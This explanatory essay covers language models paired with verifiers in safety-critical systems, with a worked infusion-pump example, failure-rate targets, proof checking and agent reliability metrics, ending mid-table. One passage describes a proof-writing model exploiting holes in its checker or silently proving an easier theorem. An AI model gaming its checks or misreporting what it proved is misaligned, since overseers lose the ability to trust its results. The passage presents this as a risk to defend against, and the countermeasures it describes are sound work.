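# Language models paired with verifiers in safety-critical use: predictability, reliability and adequate evidence

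## Language models paired with verifiers, and what safety-critical use asks of them

An LLM-verifier system pairs a large language model (LLM), which proposes an output, with a separate checker, the verifier, which accepts or rejects each proposal before anyone uses it. The output may be program code, a proof, a plan or a command to a machine. Engineers combine the two because a language model can turn a request in plain English into working code within minutes, but the way it produces text doesn't guarantee that the code is right. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to show that software meets a precise statement of what it should do, can give that guarantee, but it has remained work for specialists. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the manual effort of turning vague requirements into precise statements. Language models can now draft many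 of those statements, which makes the combination attractive in aircraft, vehicles and medical devices, where a mistake can injure someone.

### An infusion pump in two versions

The US FDA, which regulates medical devices, defines an infusion pump as a device that pumps fluids into a patient "in a controlled manner". Many pumps hold a drug library, a stored table of drugs and dose limits meant to catch programming errors. The pump that follows is invented, and so are its numbers. It delivers a drug that supports blood pressure, so too much and too little can both do harm. The nurse enters the patient's weight *w* in kilograms and the drug's concentration *c* in micrograms per millilitre. If the pump runs at *r* millilitres per hour, the patient receives

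dose = *r* · *c* / (60 · *w*) micrograms per kilogram per minute,

and the drug library sets a ceiling on that dose. With a concentration of 16, a weight of 70 and a ceiling of 0.5, the highest permitted rate is about 131 millilitres per hour.

In version A, the manufacturer runs the language model at its offices, months before any patient is involved, and no language model runs at the bedside. The model writes the code that enforces the ceiling, along with a proof that the code does so. Engineers install the code only after a proof checker has accepted the proof.

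In version B the model does run at the bedside. Every five minutes it receives the patient's blood pressure readings and proposes a new rate. A small monitor program checks that the proposed rate does not exceed the ceiling and differs from the current rate by at most 20 percent. The pump must receive an accepted rate within ten seconds.

### Propose, check, repair or refuse

Both versions run the same cycle:

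1. People write down the behaviour they want, precisely enough for a machine to check.
2. The model produces a proposal.
3. The verifier accepts it, rejects it, or runs out of time without a verdict.
4. After a rejection the reason goes back to the model, which produces a repaired proposal. The reason may be a compiler error, a proof step that does not follow, or a counterexample, meaning a concrete input on which the code misbehaves.
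5. The cycle ends when the verifier accepts something, or when the allowed time or number of attempts is used up. In the latter case the system refuses: it uses none of the proposals, and some simpler behaviour or a person takes over.

For software like that of version A, Dantas and colleagues split the work into four stages and retry any stage that fails. First the model writes code, which must then compile. Next the model must find loop invariants, statements that stay true on every pass through a loop and that a proof needs. Finally, an SMT solver, a program that decides automatically whether logical formulas can be true, determines whether any input breaks the rule. For the pump, the first draft might not compile. The second might compile, but the solver finds that it divides by zero when the nurse leaves the weight blank. The third might pass. This process could take all night without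 affecting patients.

Version B has no such slack. Suppose the pump is running at 120 millilitres per hour and the model proposes 140. The monitor rejects 140 because it exceeds the ceiling, the model tries 128, and the monitor accepts. If the ten seconds had run out first, the pump would have kept its last accepted rate and called the nurse. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes an existing tool, RvLLM, that follows the same pattern. RvLLM checks a model's responses against safety constraints while the system runs, and retries or abstains when a response fails. Ferrando also warns that in fields such as medical robotics, a call to a language model may take longer than the time available.

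### What acceptance establishes

"Verified" covers very different achievements, depending on what did the checking.

| Verifier | What its acceptance establishes |
|---|---|
| Proof checker | Each step of a written proof follows by the rules of logic, so the proved statement holds for every input it covers. |
| Model checker | No state that the modelled system can reach breaks the rule. A *bounded* model checker establishes this only up to a set number of steps. |
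| Test suite | The code gave the right result on the tests that somebody thought to write. |
| Simulator | Behaviour stayed within limits in the simulated cases, which counts for as much as the simulated patient resembles real ones. |
| Run-time monitor | This proposal, or the run so far, keeps to the monitored rule, provided the sensor readings are true. |
| Second language model | Another model judged the output acceptable. No guarantee follows, and the judgement is worth what its measured error rate makes it worth. |

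All of these check an output against a *specification*, which is a precise statement of required behaviour. The *requirement* is what people need, which the specification is meant to capture. For version A, the specification is the inequality above, which requires the dose to stay at or below the ceiling for every weight and concentration the nurse can enter. The requirement is that the patient does not receive a harmful dose. If the nurse enters a concentration of 16 but the bag contains 32, the proof still holds and the code meets its specification, but at 131 millilitres per hour the patient receives 1.0 microgram per kilogram per minute, twice the ceiling. The FDA lists the entry of a wrong concentration among the causes of hazards that a pump's makers should analyse.

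Some notation helps distinguish the other terms. Let *V* be the set of outputs the verifier accepts, *S* the set of outputs that satisfy the specification, and *R* the set of outputs that meet the requirement.

- *Soundness* means that *V* lies inside *S*: everything the verifier accepts satisfies the specification.
- *Completeness* means that *S* lies inside *V*: the verifier accepts everything that satisfies the specification.
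- A *false acceptance* is an output in *V* but outside *R*: wrong, and passed anyway.
- A *false rejection* is an output in *R* but outside *V*: right, and refused.

Soundness and completeness are defined against the specification, but the two kinds of error are defined against the requirement. A sound verifier therefore rules out false acceptance only if *S* lies inside *R*, which it does not in the case of the mislabelled bag.

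The gap between a monitor's rules and what a patient needs can also cause false rejections. Version B's monitor does two pieces of arithmetic, so it can easily be both sound and complete for its two rules. But a patient whose blood pressure collapses may need the rate to rise by half at once, which the 20 percent rule forbids. The monitor then rejects the right answer even though it is working correctly. Such rejections can also create danger later. The FDA lists as one hazard of pump use that staff have to bypass software limits so often that they stop paying attention to the limits on the display.

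No automatic checker for software in general can be sound, complete and certain to finish, a limit known since the mid-twentieth century. Designers usually give up completeness. In version A, the checker will therefore sometimes time out on correct code, which delays an engineer by a day but does not affect the patient.

Every check also depends on a *trusted base*, the set of parts whose correctness people assume rather than check when they rely on a verdict. For version A, it includes the core of the proof checker, the compiler that turns the proved code into machine instructions, and the processor in the pump. For version B, it includes the monitor's own code, the clock, the pressure sensor and the drug library. An error in any of these can make an accepted output harmful. The language model is not part of the trusted base. If the verifier is sound, a bad model causes delays and refusals,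 but every accepted output still meets the specification. This property is the reason for much of the enthusiasm about these systems.

The *fallback* is the simpler behaviour that takes over when the verifier has accepted no proposal in time. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe the usual arrangement, known as Simplex, in which a capable learned controller runs under a monitor, and a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over when the monitor detects a violation. This works well where a simple, safe action exists, such as stopping a warehouse robot. The pump has no equally safe option, because stopping deprives the patient of the drug, and keeping the last rate is safe only while the patient's condition stays the same.

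### Reliability without predictability, and the reverse

*Reliability* is the probability that a system behaves correctly over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, insist that a reliability claim must come with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. Average accuracy on a benchmark provides none of these. The conditions of use make up the *operating domain*, which for the pump might be adults in intensive care who are receiving this one drug, with a working pressure sensor.

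Whether abstaining counts as a failure depends on what the system is used for. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is unsupported and abstains or calls a person. This seems right for a system that drafts reports, but it is only sometimes right for version B, because the FDA's definition of an infusion delivery error includes under-delivery and delay as well as over-delivery. A pump that abstains in every difficult case could make no wrong proposals and still leave patients without their drug.

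*Predictability* is the degree to which people can forecast outcomes, running time and failures before they occur. A system can be predictable without being reliable, and the reverse is also possible. A pump whose motor runs 8 percent fast at every setting is unreliable, because it misses its accuracy requirement on every use. Yet anyone who has measured it once can predict what it will do tomorrow, and a nurse could correct for it. A version B pump that makes one dangerous error in a hundred thousand hours is far more reliable but much less predictable if the errors share no drug, type of patient or pattern in the readings. Nobody can narrow the operating domain to exclude those errors, or know when a nurse needs to be at the bedside.

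One may want to forecast three things about an LLM-verifier system: what it will do with a given input, how long it will take, and when it will fail, meaning under which conditions and with how much warning. In version A, the proof establishes part of what the system will do for all inputs. In version B, the monitor only keeps the outcome within limits, and the model may propose 118 today and 126 tomorrow from the same readings. The time taken hardly matters for version A but is critical for version B.

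Dantas and colleagues also name three kinds of unpredictability that keep such systems out of critical use: the cycle may never end, it may consume unlimited time and memory, and engineers cannot relate a model's ability to the total delay, particularly when that ability drifts. All three concern how the cycle runs. A pump with none of these problems could still deliver a rate that satisfies the specification but harms the patient.

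### How rare a dangerous failure has to be

A system is *safety-critical* if its failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage the environment. Industries that build such systems set numerical requirements for safety. The most general set is in a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), known as IEC 61508. It grades safety functions by *integrity level*. Each level sets how rare dangerous failures must be and how much evidence a manufacturer needs. For functions that operate continuously or must act often, the unit is dangerous failures per hour. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines this measure as an average frequency over a given period, so a few hours without a dangerous failure do not establish it.

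| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures of one unit running without pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | more than 11 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | more than 114 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | more than 1,140 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | more than 11,400 years |

The IEC accepts no target below 10⁻⁹ for a single system because it considers this about the best that relatively complex systems can achieve. A 2025 draft of the next edition of its standard, distributed by iTeh Standards, keeps this limit.

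Civil aviation uses the same figure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), grades each failure condition by its effect. A catastrophic condition, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, so that it is not expected to occur during the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. No single failure may cause such a condition, however improbable that failure is calculated to be. The FAA adds that meeting the figure is some evidence of compliance but not necessarily enough.

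Neither scheme governs the pump. IEC 61508 excludes medical equipment that complies with IEC 60601, a separate series of standards. A failure that killed one patient would probably count as "hazardous" on the FAA's scale, with a limit on the order of 10⁻⁷. The numbers are still useful for comparison. Suppose version B had to stay below 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. At twelve proposals an hour, fewer than one in 120 million proposals could lead to a harmful rate being accepted. A model that is right 99 percent of the time makes a wrong proposal about every eight hours. If every wrong proposal would be dangerous once accepted, the rest of the system has to stop all but roughly one in 1.2 million of them.

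Engineers can measure the rate at which hardware wears out. A design mistake causes *systematic* failure, which recurs whenever the same conditions do, and the IEC concedes that its probability cannot in general be quantified. Under the standard, a manufacturer can still claim the target after meeting all of the requirements for that level. For software, the figure in the table therefore partly reflects how carefully people worked and is not derived from a count of failures.

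### Four views of adequate evidence

People who work on these systems hold roughly four positions on what would justify using either pump in a hospital. Some think a sound verifier is enough to make an unreliable model safe to use, because it rejects any output that violates the specification. Others, including Pan and colleagues, hold that reliability is a property of the whole deployed system, including the nurse and the network, and has to be measured in that system. A more cautious group wants to contain the model at run time with a monitor and a verified fallback, or keep it out of the control loop altogether. Certification bodies ask for evidence in proportion to the possible harm and to how far people rely on a tool without rechecking its output. For infusion pumps, the FDA recommends gathering that evidence into an *assurance case*, a structured argument that the device is safe enough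 for a stated use.

Using a language model paired with a verifier in a safety-critical system raises four questions. Does the propose-and-check cycle finish in predictable time, as it does under the assumptions of a theorem by Dantas and colleagues? Does an output that passes the check meet the requirement? How often do wrong outputs pass when the model may try again after every rejection? Can anyone demonstrate a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁷ per hour before deployment, and does that evidence still apply after the manufacturer changes the model?

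## The view that a sound verifier makes an unreliable model safe to use

People who hold this view accept that language models make mistakes, but claim that a good enough checker makes the mistakes harmless. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that when language models write proofs, it "doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review the code.

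The argument rests on three premises:

1. *No bypass.* Nothing takes effect unless the verifier has accepted it, and what takes effect is exactly what the verifier examined.
2. *Soundness.* Everything the verifier accepts satisfies the specification.
3. *A working trusted base.* The checker's core, the processor and everything else behind the verdict behave as the verifier assumes.

It follows that no output that takes effect violates the specification. This argument doesn't depend on the model's error rate, so the conclusion holds whether the model is right half the time or once in a hundred attempts. If attempts are independent, the better model needs two on average and the worse one needs a hundred, but no violation from either takes effect. The conclusion also holds for a model that tries to get a bad output past the verifier, because soundness covers every possible output, however unlikely.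 A verifier that catches only most mistakes provides no such guarantee, because the number that get through depends on how many the model makes.

Concluding from this that patients are safe requires a further premise, *adequacy*, which is that whatever satisfies the specification also meets the requirement. The argument itself does not support this premise.

### From checked plans to checked effects

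*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) turned the argument into a general design for planning. A language model generates candidate plans, which a set of critics then checks. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether each action is possible at its point in the plan and whether there are enough resources. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and may themselves be language models. A controller combines the critics' objections into feedback for the next attempt, which may be a simple rejection, a list of everything wrong with the plan, or a suggested alternative. The system outputs a plan only when every hard critic has accepted it. Its soundness therefore depends on the hard critics, while its completeness depends on whether the model ever generates a suitable plan.

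In their tests, GPT-4 alone produced plans that ran without errors and reached the goal only about 12 percent of the time. With VAL, an established plan checker, as the hard critic, success rose to 82 percent within 15 rounds in Blocks World, a classic puzzle about stacking blocks, and to 70 percent in a logistics problem. When the researchers disguised the names of the blocks and actions, success with VAL was only about 10 percent. This low figure doesn't undermine the argument, because the system mostly returned no plan, and any plan it did return was correct by VAL's model. When GPT-4 replaced the external checker and criticised its own answers to graph-colouring problems, it did worse than with no critic, because it passed over correct answers and ended with wrong ones.

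The claim about verifiers has held up better than the claim that language models cannot plan. Kambhampati and colleagues based the claim about planning on evidence from the models of 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) reports that Claude, the company's language model, wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days of largely autonomous work, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to plan. But the claim about verifiers looks stronger than ever. The proof's 13 million lines are too many for anyone to read carefully, and no one has to, because the proof checker Lean examines every step. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) treats LLM-Modulo as a planning method. Several companies now use the same loop, with a proof checker as the hard critic, to produce proofs with language models.

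Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees about both an AI system's outputs and their effects in the world. Their approach has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The best guarantee is a proof covering all inputs. If nobody can find one, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation is acceptable, or failing that, an estimate of such a bound that converges to the correct value with more computation. The AI system can be built in any way and may remain a black box.

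They argue against relying on tests alone because testers may miss things. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. They also cite the history of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison is fair, though bridge builders could also learn from those collapses.

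Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how trustworthy they are. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of physical law rank higher still. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, backed a similar approach with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI. Under its plan, AI would help write the world models and proofs, and a verified gatekeeper would allow or block the actions of another AI system. The largest results since then that fit this pattern are in software, where the world model is comparatively easy to write down because it describes a processor and an operating system.

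### A dose limit, from contract to proof

Version A of the infusion pump shows the argument at its best. Suppose that the code receives the weight *w*, the concentration *c* and the requested rate *q*, all whole numbers in the same units as before, and returns the rate *r* at which the pump will run. With the ceiling at 0.5, the dose formula simplifies to *r* · *c* ≤ 30 · *w*. Engineers write the specification as a contract. Its *precondition* states what the code may assume about its inputs, and its *postcondition* what the code must then deliver:

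```
requires   1 <= w <= 300,  1 <= c <= 1000,  0 <= q <= 999
ensures    0 <= r <= q
ensures    r * c <= 30 * w
ensures    r == q   or   (r + 1) * c > 30 * w
```

The last line forbids the code to cut the rate further than the ceiling demands. Without it, code that always returned zero would pass.

The model's first draft works out the highest permitted rate, rounds it to the nearest whole number, and returns that or the requested rate, whichever is lower:

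```
limit = (30 * w + c / 2) / c;
return q < limit ? q : limit;
```

For a 70-kilogram patient and a concentration of 16, the code correctly gives a limit of 131, so a test with typical adult values would pass. The verifier instead combines the code, the precondition and the *negation* of the postcondition into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether any numbers make it true. The solver returns *w* = 3, *c* = 60 and *q* = 2. The exact limit for this newborn is 1.5 millilitres per hour, but the code rounds it up to 2, which gives a dose of 0.67, a third over the ceiling.

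This counterexample goes back to the model, which removes the rounding:

```
limit = (30 * w) / c;
return q < limit ? q : limit;
```

Whole-number division discards the remainder, so 30 · *w* = *limit* · *c* + *m*, where the remainder *m* is at least 0 and less than *c*. So *limit* · *c* ≤ 30 · *w*, and since *r* never exceeds *limit*, the ceiling holds. If *r* is less than *q*, then *r* equals *limit*, and (*limit* + 1) · *c* = 30 · *w* − *m* + *c*, which is more than 30 · *w*, so the last line of the contract holds too. Division by zero cannot occur because *c* is at least 1, and the multiplication cannot overflow because 30 · *w* is at most 9,000. The proof checker accepts these steps, and the result covers all 300 million permitted combinations of weight, concentration and requested rate, regardless of how many drafts the model needed.

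### Checking some runs and checking all of them

The dose-limit code has no loop, so a solver can cover everything it does with one formula. The pump's main program loops for as long as the pump is on, so bounded model checking covers only a limited number of passes. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a survey of the widely used checker of that name, describes how the tool unrolls the program *k* times, adds the negation of the safety rule, and gives the resulting formula to a solver. Any solution is a concrete run that breaks the rule. If there is no solution, no run breaks the rule within *k* passes, but the program could still break it on a later pass.

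That gap can matter. Suppose the program makes one pass a minute and each time adds the volume delivered, in tenths of a millilitre, to a running total. At a steady 120 millilitres per hour, the total grows by 20 each minute. It is stored in a 16-bit integer with a maximum value of 32,767. A check with *k* = 1,440 covers a full day of operation and finds no error, but the total overflows on pass 1,639, a little over 27 hours after the start.

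*k*-induction extends the result to runs of any length. It asks the solver to establish two things:

- *Base case:* the rule holds in the first *k* states of every run.
- *Induction step:* whenever the rule has held in *k* consecutive states, wherever in a run they occur, it holds in the next one too.

Together these cover every run, as in ordinary mathematical induction. For the running total, the induction step fails because a total of 32,760 obeys the rule but the next pass breaks it. The tool can therefore detect the problem without unrolling 1,639 passes.

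Larger values of *k* help when a rule is true but the solver cannot prove it from a single state. For example, suppose the pump caps each requested rate at 131 in one pass and applies it in the next, and the rule is that the applied rate never exceeds 131. With *k* = 1, the solver may start from a state in which an uncapped 500 is already waiting, and it reports that the step fails, although no real run reaches that state. With *k* = 2, the program has made at least one pass before the state being checked, so the waiting value has been capped and the step succeeds. Some true rules cannot be proved with any *k* that is practical for a tool to try, so people or language models have to supply an extra invariant.

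### Proofs for 123 libraries

The obvious objection to formal verification used to be how much work it took. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that verifying seL4, the first general-purpose operating system kernel with a formal proof of correctness, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presents machine-checked proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries during a project of a few weeks with the formal-methods company Theorem.

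Anthropic and Theorem started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by *fuzzing*. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds arbitrary data to a library to see whether it crashes. They turned 239 of these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could test only a tiny fraction of them. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker, examined them.

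The theorems describe each program running as a single thread, with all its library code linked in beforehand and a fixed memory budget, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. Most computers use other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code, and the proofs do not apply to that code. They also cover only what a program does when it enters a library through one of the 239 tests. Claude fixed bugs during the work, so some proofs apply to a repaired version rather than the one people had been using. For some targets, the team could write the specification but not prove it.

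*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes a body of proofs 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. The seL4 proof established that the kernel does what its specification describes, whereas most of the new theorems establish only that a program does not crash. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a blank square would satisfy them. For an infusion pump, a proof of this kind would rule out a program that halts mid-infusion, but it would not show that the dose was correct.

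According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026, in Russian), Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to its published standard. It wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language too, with a proof that the interpreter follows Python's rules. Despite having this proof, the project's team tested the interpreter by running more than 1.7 million random programs through both it and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the disagreements, about 850 at that rate, were known edge cases.

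### Bugs in verifiers and underneath them

Verifiers are software, so they can have bugs too, which casts doubt on the premise that they are sound. The usual evidence includes *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), which predates the age of language models. It describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including some in every compiler they tested. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, also produced wrong results, but only in parts that the proof did not cover. About six years of processor time revealed no wrong results from the verified parts.

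Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three distributed systems whose designers had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users, and some undermined the verification itself. Most occurred where the verified code relied on something unverified, such as the operating system, that did not behave as the proof assumed.

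Both studies show that the argument's premises can fail in practice, mostly the premise that the trusted base works, but neither refutes the argument itself. Such failures still occur. The Ethereum Foundation describes gaps that came to light after a formal verification of SP1 Hypercube, a system for producing cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Some were known limits of the verification, and others were new.

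Defenders of this view respond by reducing the amount of software that must be trusted. Proof checkers such as Rocq and Lean separate finding a proof from checking it. A language model or any other unreliable tool may search for the proof, and a small kernel then checks each step. A bug in the search can waste time, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted. An ordinary bounded model checker lacks this separation, so its users have to trust the whole solver when it reports that no violation exists. Some solvers can now write out their reasoning for a small program to recheck, and the makers of version A should require this.

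A finished proof is also a file that others can check with a different program. Anthropic checked its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with a second, independently written kernel. A bug in one kernel is unlikely to recur in the other, though both would share any flaw in the logic they implement.

Proving things about machine code shrinks the trusted base further, because the compiler no longer has to be trusted. This is why Anthropic and Theorem worked on compiled programs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reason for a proof that covers a whole Linux program on x86, a far more common processor type than RISC-V. If the makers of version A proved the dose limit for the machine code, a compiler bug of the sort that Csmith finds could no longer break it.

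The part that people still have to trust can be large. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, containing the specifications and the description of the processor. Reviewing only the trusted lines is far less work than reviewing everything, since there are about 250 lines of proof for each one, but 26,000 lines can easily contain a mistake. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proof covers a small program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole of Signal's library.

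A language model that has learned to get proofs accepted may find a hole in the proof checker, or may prove an easier theorem than the one it was given without disclosing the change. The older studies did not have to consider this danger because engineers do not go looking for holes in the checker. Axiom, a company that builds proof-writing agents, guards against it with a separate program that compares the theorem proved with the theorem requested. Chaudhuri and colleagues accept a proof only against a specification that has already been approved. Both measures enforce the no-bypass premise, and any serious version of this argument now needs something like them. Axiom still has people review the specification and the step that translates the program into Lean.

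### Proofs about patients

Even if the checker is perfect, one can object that a theorem about version A concerns only whole numbers in a program. The drug's effect on a patient is a matter of physiology, and nobody can prove it. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a general form of this objection, that the world may be too complex for anyone to model accurately enough.

Their basic reply is that such proofs are conditional. A proof shows that the specification holds if the world behaves as a given model of the world describes, and that model can include its own uncertainty. Because no equation predicts human behaviour, they suggest listing everything a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to establish safety for each possibility.

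In the mislabelled-bag example, the nurse enters a concentration of 16 but the bag contains 32. If the world model allows for either concentration, the highest rate that anyone can prove safe for a 70-kilogram patient falls from 131 to 65 millilitres per hour. This protects a patient with the wrong bag, but it also limits every patient with the right bag to half the dose otherwise permitted, which may be too little for a drug that keeps blood pressure up. The manufacturer would do better to add a scanner that reads the bag's barcode, so that the world model no longer has to allow for the error. The scanner and the pharmacy's labels then become part of the trusted base.

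Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the objection applies to every method. A hospital that tries out a pump for six months and then relies on it assumes that future patients will resemble those in the trial. A world model at least makes such assumptions explicit, so experts can dispute them and a monitor can detect when one stops holding. I think this is their best reply, although making an assumption explicit doesn't make it true. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would be able to help build accurate world models. Whether or not that argument holds for very powerful systems, it doesn't help with an infusion pump.

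Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to calculate how accurate the world model would have to be. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Version B makes twelve proposals an hour. Suppose its maker had a model of how blood pressure responds to the drug, and a proof that no accepted rate harms the modelled patient. The chance of harm in an hour is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)¹², or roughly 12ε. To bring that bound below 10⁻⁷, ε has to be below about 8 × 10⁻⁹, or about one error in 120 million steps. Some of those errors would do no harm, so the true risk may be lower than the bound. But the proof does not establish ε, which can be found only by comparing the model with what happens to real patients.

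## The view that reliability has to be measured on the whole system

No proof establishes a world model's error rate, how often nurses will enter the wrong concentration, how long the language model will take to answer over a busy hospital network, or how often the monitor will reject a rate that the patient needed. Pan and colleagues want engineers to measure such things on the deployed system. They give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong, although no component appears to have failed on its own.

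Testing the parts separately can even make a change look like an improvement when it makes the system less reliable. Suppose version B's model takes three seconds per proposal and the monitor accepts 90 percent of its proposals. Three attempts fit into the ten seconds, so if attempts are independent, the pump falls back on its last rate in 0.1³, or 0.1 percent, of decisions. The manufacturer then installs a better model, whose proposals pass 95 percent of the time but take four and a half seconds each. Only two attempts now fit, so the pump falls back in 0.05², or 0.25 percent, of decisions. The new model would do better in a test of the model alone, but the pump would call the nurse two and a half times as often.

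Average accuracy also does not show how a system fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are language models that act through software tools. They point out that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails equally often at random. A hospital could narrow the operating domain to exclude the failures of the first agent, but not those of the second. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but they argue that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that, until this changes, accuracy alone leaves out much of what a user needs to know.

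### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. *Consistency* means behaving the same way when conditions are the same, and *robustness* means continuing to work when conditions change. *Predictability* concerns only whether an agent's stated confidence predicts its success, which is narrower than whether a system's behaviour can be forecast in general. *Safety* covers how often an agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

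| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Trajectory, distribution | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Trajectory, sequence | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
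| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool names change, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy when the instructions are reworded, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | How close each confidence rating is to the actual result |
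| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For outcome consistency, let *p* be the share of runs of one task that succeed:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)².

A task scores 1 if all five of its runs succeed or all five fail. It scores 0.36 if four of the five succeed, and an even split would score 0.

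For calibration, the researchers group the tasks into bins by stated confidence. If bin *b* holds *n*_b of the *N* tasks, with average confidence *c*_b and actual success rate *a*_b, then

calibration error = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) · |*a*_b − *c*_b|.

The Brier score compares confidence with the result task by task. With *y* = 1 for a success and *y* = 0 for a failure,

Brier error = average over tasks of (*c* − *y*)².

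The metrics in the table are 1 minus these errors. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose two hypothetical models are both right 80 percent of the time. The first always states a confidence of 80 percent. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide when to call a nurse, and it scores 0.84 on the Brier metric, where higher is better. The second states 95 percent whenever it is right and 20 percent whenever it is wrong. Its calibration error is 0.08, but its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, and it scores 0.99. A manufacturer should prefer the second model, even though its calibration is worse.

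Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score as the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. They leave out safety because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent could still have a high average.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

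Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the data formats and made tools fail with 20 percent probability. Agents rated their own confidence after finishing, and another language model judged whether they had broken any rules. No separate verifier accepted or rejected the agents' actions, so the results describe only the part of an LLM-verifier system that proposes actions.

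Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, includes the newer models. In this selection of its results, each cell gives GAIA first and τ-bench second.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Brier score | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 12.9% / 20.5% | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.49 / 0.38 | 0.73 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.70 |
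| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 46.7% / 59.0% | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.77 / 0.53 | 0.74 / 0.72 |
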